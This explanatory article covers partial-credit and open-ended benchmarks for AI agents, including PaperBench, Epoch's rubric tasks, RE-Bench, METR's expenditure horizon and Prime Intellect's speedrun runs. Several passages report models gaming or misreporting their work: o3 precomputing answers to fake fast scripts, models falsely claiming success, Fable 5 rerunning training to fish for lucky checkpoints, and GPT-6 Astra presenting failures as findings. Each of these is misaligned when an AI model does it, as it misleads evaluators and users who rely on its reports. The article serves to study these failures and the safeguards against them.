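| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, full time | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

No agent fully replicated any paper, so counting only completed replications would have given every agent a zero. The graded scores clearly separate the agents, but they depend on the setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than o1 when the agents could stop early, but lower when they couldn't.

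For the human comparison, eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning attempted four papers, with three attempts at each. They could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison favours the people, because it takes the best of three human attempts at each paper. The scores over time are more informative, because they show that o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour, and that the people overtook it after about a day. A single pass or fail at the end would not have shown where o1 got stuck.

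These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was more than 30 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. Later results can also be hard to compare with the first ones, because a full run is expensive. Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000 before grading. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) instead used a small selection of papers from PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code and never runs it. o1 scored 43.4% on all of Code-Dev but 24.4% on the full benchmark, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

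### Counting steps in a fixed order

Some tasks have a natural sequence of steps, so a tester can score an agent by how far it gets. Google DeepMind divided agent tasks into milestones in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute counts completed steps in its multi-step exercises.

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent completes each with probability q, and the attempt ends at its first failure. The expected number of completed steps is

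q(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

while the chance of finishing the whole task is q^n, as in the earlier example of a task that needs ten skills. With ten steps and the same success rates:

| Success rate per step | Expected steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 11% |
| 95% | 7.6 | 60% |

An agent with a 60% chance of completing each step would have an 89% chance of never finishing the task in 20 attempts, but the average number of steps it completed would already place it above a weaker agent.

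Counting completed steps works less well when one step is much harder than the others. If the fourth of ten steps succeeds 5% of the time and the other nine succeed 90% of the time, the agent completes 2.6 steps on average. Raising its success rate on the last six steps from 90% to 99% lifts the average only to 2.7, because the agent rarely reaches them. Raising the rate on the fourth step from 5% to 90% lifts it to 5.9. The count stalls and then jumps, much as accuracy does. A tester can measure progress on the later steps by starting some attempts after the hard step.

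A rubric tree is less exposed to this, since an agent that fails one experiment can still earn credit for another. Many requirements still depend on earlier ones, though. PaperBench's rubrics list requirements roughly in order of dependence but don't record exactly which depend on which. Starace and colleagues suggest adding these links, which would help readers tell whether many failures came from one early mistake or from separate ones.

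### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch AI has applied graded scoring to tasks that its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the work by hand, using rubrics that reflect the standards it sets for employees. A model's score is the share of rubric items it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

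*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Counting only passes would have given all six a score of zero, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Under graded scoring, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index.

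A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported 65% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in one update while OpenAI's did not improve. Counting passes would not have shown this either.

With so few tasks, though, a handful can determine the result. An average gap of 17 points over 11 tasks could come from gaps of 47 points on four tasks and no gap on the other seven.

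Another test with partial credit ranked the same two models in the opposite order. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over. This exclusion might account for part of the gap. It's also quite possible that each model is better at a different sort of work, or that the two tests reward different parts of the same work.

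### Easy items and disputed weights

Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier rubric items, so a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models could propose promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

On a rubric with 13 easy items and 7 hard ones, all weighted equally, a model that meets every easy item and no hard one scores 65%. A model that meets 9 easy items and 4 hard ones gets the same score. The first model can gain points only by meeting hard items, so its score may not move for a long time.

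Weighting items by difficulty would help with this, but PaperBench weights them by importance. The reported scores imply that code requirements carry about half the total weight or slightly more. An agent that wrote flawless code and never ran it would therefore score about 50%, more than the best human attempts averaged.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. Swapping the weights of the main and extra experiments in the made-up rubric would lower the same attempt's score from 50% to 33%. Starace and colleagues accept that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. The choice of weights can also change rankings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were both free to stop early, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 16 points on code, but o1 earned three times as much of the credit for execution. A designer who cared mainly about working experiments would have ranked o1 first.

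Publishing the score for each type of requirement, as Starace and colleagues did, lets readers see such reversals. Readers who have the individual grades can also recompute the total under several reasonable sets of weights and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### Work that nobody can use

In one of Epoch's research tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like this may meet many rubric items and still be worse than no report, because it would mislead a reader who trusted it.

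Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or sent back every October output if an employee had submitted it. Such work can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Finding them is harder when the agent doesn't report any. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office tasks that span several apps, cites an analysis in which models wrongly reported success in 72% to 91% of their failures, depending on the model.

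Zapier records the fraction of checks that an agent passed but leaves it out of the headline score, which counts only tasks completed from start to finish. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Both rules keep customers from mistaking a nearly correct result for a usable one. However, the fraction of checks passed may be more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving.

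Scores can rise above zero even under a strict standard. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators judge whether an agent's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, roughly double Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Partial credit is most useful while no model can complete any of a test's tasks.

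### Working for the grader

An agent can also raise its score by producing work that looks right to the judge. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing high ratings from an AI grader, even when the user wanted something else. This is one writer's impression, but it is a reason to be careful with partial-credit scores from AI judges.

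PaperBench guards against gaming by hiding the rubric from agents and having the judge decide one narrow requirement at a time. A judge that has to find a specific function in the code is probably harder to impress than one that rates a whole piece of work from 1 to 10. Hamada and colleagues tried that kind of rating on correct solutions and found that it predicted ability poorly. The PaperBench testers also searched the agents' logs for banned websites, such as those with the original code, and set the scores to zero for the 10 of 646 runs with violations. Starace and colleagues still can't rule out loopholes among so many requirements, and they suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

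Epoch avoids the problem by using human graders. This makes the test much smaller, and graders can disagree about whether a chart is cluttered.

### Whether partial scores predict full success

PaperBench offers some evidence that a model can earn more partial credit without getting closer to replicating a finding. When o1 had to use its full time, its score for code rose from 19.5% to 43.3%, but its score for execution fell from 5.7% to 4.5% and its score for results stayed at zero.

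The correlation between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full benchmark was only 0.48, so one explained about 23% of the variance in the other. That is low for two tests that share the same code requirements. A longer run suggests that scores on the later requirements, execution and matching results, depend on different factors from the code score. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1's code score did not improve, but its execution score rose to 7.4% and its score for matching results rose from zero to 1.4%. This evidence all comes from one early reasoning model, and newer agents may be much better at running the code they write.

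As with the ten-skill task, a model can get a high partial score while rarely completing a task. A model that independently meets each of 20 requirements 82% of the time meets them all in only 1.9% of attempts. If the failures were instead concentrated in a few tasks, a model with the same 82% average could complete most of the others. Epoch found that no model fully passed any task, so Claude Fable 5.2's failures were spread across all of them.

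Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. One case can't show that partial scores predict which tasks models will complete next. To test that, researchers would record the partial scores on tasks that every model still fails, then check whether models later complete the highest-scoring tasks first.

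## Tasks with no maximum score

Even the most detailed rubric stops at 100%, but on some tasks a better result is nearly always possible, such as a slightly faster program or a trained model with a slightly lower loss. Scoring agents by their best result on these tasks keeps strong agents from all getting the same perfect mark. Most tests of this kind come from AI research and engineering, where a computer can measure the result.

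### RE-Bench

METR released RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, in 2024. Each problem, or environment, starts with a working solution that the agent has to improve. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one in which the agent must make a fine-tuning script run faster while still producing the same model weights. In another, the agent must write a faster kernel, a small program that does a specific calculation on a graphics chip.

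Seconds and losses have different units, so RE-Bench places each result on a scale between the starting solution and a strong reference solution:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Suppose a script takes 300 seconds at the start and the reference version takes 100. A version that takes 150 seconds scores 0.75, and one that takes 80 seconds scores 1.1, because an agent can score higher than the reference.

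RE-Bench also compared agents with human experts at different time budgets. The agents did better when both had little time, but the experts did better when both had a lot.

### Where the two curves cross

METR (2026), in *Expenditure Horizon*, turned that crossing point into a measure. An agent's expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. In a note published three days later, METR (2026) gave a formal definition:

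horizon = the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x)

A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars, and H(x) is the person's. The agent's spending includes the computers it uses for experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. With this many records, METR could estimate how much an improvement costs when people make it.

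Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and shortened training by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' for the same records, so METR scaled them up to match, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

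### Six runs of up to $10,000

METR then ran each of six models as an autonomous agent, starting from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days.

The agents logged progress in every run, but much of it was noise. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best measurement tends to keep a lucky one. If 100 versions of a program are equally fast and the measurement error is normally distributed, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 standard deviations faster than it really is. METR therefore did at least 40 re-runs of every solution that an agent had logged as progress. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so both had a horizon of $0.

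The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with a real speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. At METR's rate, a person with the full $10,000 would have achieved a 4% speedup.

An agent that is good value for the first $3,000 may not produce the same gain if it is run again. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches clears them quickly, leaving little for a second run. A horizon will therefore be shorter if other agents have already worked on the problem. They had in this case, since at least one of the first 78 records was AI-generated.

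The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the improvements and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest was too closely fitted to the exact target. One of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, impressed the maintainer, but most were small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models. Counting only what the maintainer would accept, Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 0.9%, which a person could have delivered for roughly $2,250.

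### How much the human price matters

The horizon depends on how many hours people need to make an improvement, which nobody measured directly. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and METR did not count that time. Spread over that person's 18 records, it adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. A 1% improvement could easily take twice as long as METR estimated.

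METR recalculated the horizons of its two best models with a lower and a higher price:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models swap places in the first row, although METR describes their order as roughly preserved. The horizons also change far more than the human cost does. Cutting that cost to two fifths of its original value reduces Opus 4.8's horizon to about a twenty-seventh, because the agent then stays ahead only at the very start of its run. METR warns in a later note that the horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, since a small shift in either can move their crossing point a long way.

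The $14,400 is also more than the agent was allowed to spend. A person would need that much to match a speedup of 1.44%, so the calculation seems to assume that the agent would have made no further progress. The speedups, about 1.5% and 1%, don't depend on the human price and are easier to trust than the horizons.

The difference between the two models could also be due to luck, because METR ran each model only once. Its error bands account for noise in the timings but not for the chance that the same model would have found better or worse ideas on a second run.

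### One day or nine

All the models METR tested were soon out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were missing. The AI company Prime Intellect included all three in a larger experiment in August 2026. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which measures the number of training steps, rather than the time, needed to reach the target loss.

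The agents had no internet access and started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The latest human record claim was 2,600 steps, so Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of the 690-step gap it closed. The table compares each model's best run after 24 hours with its final result.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
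| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 28% | 34% | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 27% | 2.0 |

After a day, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 were nearly level. By the end, Kimi K3 had closed almost twice as much of the gap, but it had also run for longer. A curve of score against time or money shows how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the budget, which neither column shows alone. Readers can use it to compare the models at any budget that both reached. Prime Intellect drew such curves, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether it compared models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of text produced.

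Small differences in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model typically ended their first day about 54 steps apart, or 8 points on this scale. That is more than the first-day gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5, and more than the final gap between the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the best one after about a day, so the final scores come from good runs rather than typical ones.

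A run that a tester stops after 24 hours can also differ from one in which the agent was told it had 24 hours. An agent told it has a week may spend the first day building tools, while one told it has a day might pursue quick gains immediately. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget in advance.

When a model's score levels off early as spending rises, one score at a generous budget is enough. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 followed this pattern, finding little and then ceasing to improve. The gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 instead grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount. A curve like that has no natural point at which to read off a single score, but testers can report the gain per doubling or the cost of reaching a chosen score.

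Budgets affect trends as well as rankings. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their time horizons, part of their apparent progress comes from higher spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. That figure covers the cost of running the model, but in METR's speedrun, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so most of the cost would have remained even with a cheap model.

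### Epoch's missing training method

An agent on the speedrun can make progress by combining known tricks. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its runs, including Fable 5's. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that requires an invention.

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. Each model's score was its method's gain over the baseline divided by SDPO's gain.

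GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that broke the rules, the score fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, and Owen and Bye attribute its reported improvement to random noise.

Owen and Bye think Sol's small gain came from copying earlier methods that it had access to, so the 15% does not measure how close Sol came to inventing SDPO. A continuous score shows how good the result is, but someone still has to read the work to find out whether it contains a new idea.

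Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data also fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. These models therefore struggle to carry out an idea even when they don't have to think of it. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) similarly found that leading models struggled to re-create known NanoGPT improvements from detailed hints.

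### What one percent is worth

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36% of the gap to the best human result in Prime Intellect's speedrun and 15% in Epoch's test. Averaging the two figures would make little sense because the speedrun gives quick feedback and rewards many small adjustments, while Epoch's task depended on finding and implementing one good idea. The percentages also depend on the human result used as the reference. If the best human speedrun had stopped at 2,900 steps, Fable 5 would have closed 145% of the gap instead of 82%.

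Progress within a single task is also uneven. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over the next week or so. People also find later gains harder, so a score that rises by 41 points in a day and then takes another week to rise by 41 more doesn't necessarily mean the model is running out of ability. METR estimates that the first 18 or so speedrun records cost people only about $200 for each 1% gain, largely because contributors were importing techniques that others had already developed. After that, each 1% cost about $2,500.

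The expenditure horizon partly corrects for this, because it converts a percentage into what people would pay for it at that stage of the contest. Someone who reused the $200 price today would value Opus 4.8's 1.5% at $300 instead of $3,750. The correction works only if the price is stable near the starting point. METR found that the price was stable between training times of about 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, but doubts that it would be over a wider range.

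Equal increases in score do not necessarily mean equal gains in ability, just as on a capability index. Testers can still rank models by their results on the same task, with the same starting point and budget.

The starting point can also make a model look more inventive than it is. METR first ran the speedrun from a much older record, the 12th, but discarded those runs after finding that Opus 4.7 was applying later improvements from memory. But a very recent starting point may already include the improvements that agents find most easily.

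### Runs that cost thousands of dollars

A multiple-choice test can include thousands of questions, but METR's experiment had only six runs, with a combined limit of $60,000, and Epoch's main comparison covered only two models and one human invention. Fable 5's best speedrun used eight chips for almost nine days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours.

With so few runs, luck in the search for ideas can affect the results more than measurement error does. In Prime Intellect's contest, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or about 1.6% of the 3,290 steps the agents started with. That is as large as the speedup METR measured for Opus 4.8. The comparison is loose, because the two contests have different rules and agents made much larger gains in Prime Intellect's, but it is a good reason not to rank METR's two best models on one run each.

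Tests closer to the work of leading laboratories would need more computing time. OpenRSI, a group planning a benchmark of real model-development projects, lists one pre-training task at 18,432 GPU-hours per run, about six times what Epoch gave each model. Testers may have to settle for smaller, less realistic tasks if they want to run them more than once.

### Gaming an open-ended score

An agent that can see how its score is calculated may find it easier to change the measurement than to improve the result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed its score in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's set of programming tasks, and in 30% of runs on RE-Bench (39 of 128). On the RE-Bench task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, o3 did so in all 21 runs, for example by calculating the answer in advance and storing it so that the script appeared very fast.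 METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there, though the tasks were also harder.

Cheating can distort an open-ended score more than a pass-or-fail score. A false pass adds one point, but when a task is scored on speed, a script that appears to finish in almost no time can beat every legitimate result and raise a model's average enormously.

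METR redesigned its speedrun after watching agents try to cheat on early versions. A protected program now times the run, checks that the model is untrained at the start and calculates the loss. These measures stop an agent from faking a time, but not from exploiting chance variation between runs. In Epoch's test, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

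Prime Intellect made this harder by requiring eight training runs on fixed random seeds for each claimed record. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that a recipe with no real advantage would reach by luck about once in a thousand tries. An agent that submits hundreds of claims could still have one pass by luck, so fresh runs after the agent has finished, like METR's 40 repeats, are a stronger check.

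### When agents win at every budget

The score on an optimisation task can keep rising after agents overtake people, but the expenditure horizon cannot. If an agent does better than a person at every budget, their curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR suggests that testers could then compare how much a person and an agent would have to spend to reach the same result, which is meaningful as long as people can reach it. Beyond that point, testers could still measure how much agents spend on each further 1% improvement.

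Even if agents won the speedrun at every budget, that would not mean they had automated AI research. METR chose the contest because it has one clear goal and cheap, automatic scoring, and much of research has neither. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the slowest parts of the work limit how fast the whole project can go. If this kind of optimisation took up a fifth of a project and agents made it a hundred times faster, the project would go only about 1.25 times as fast.
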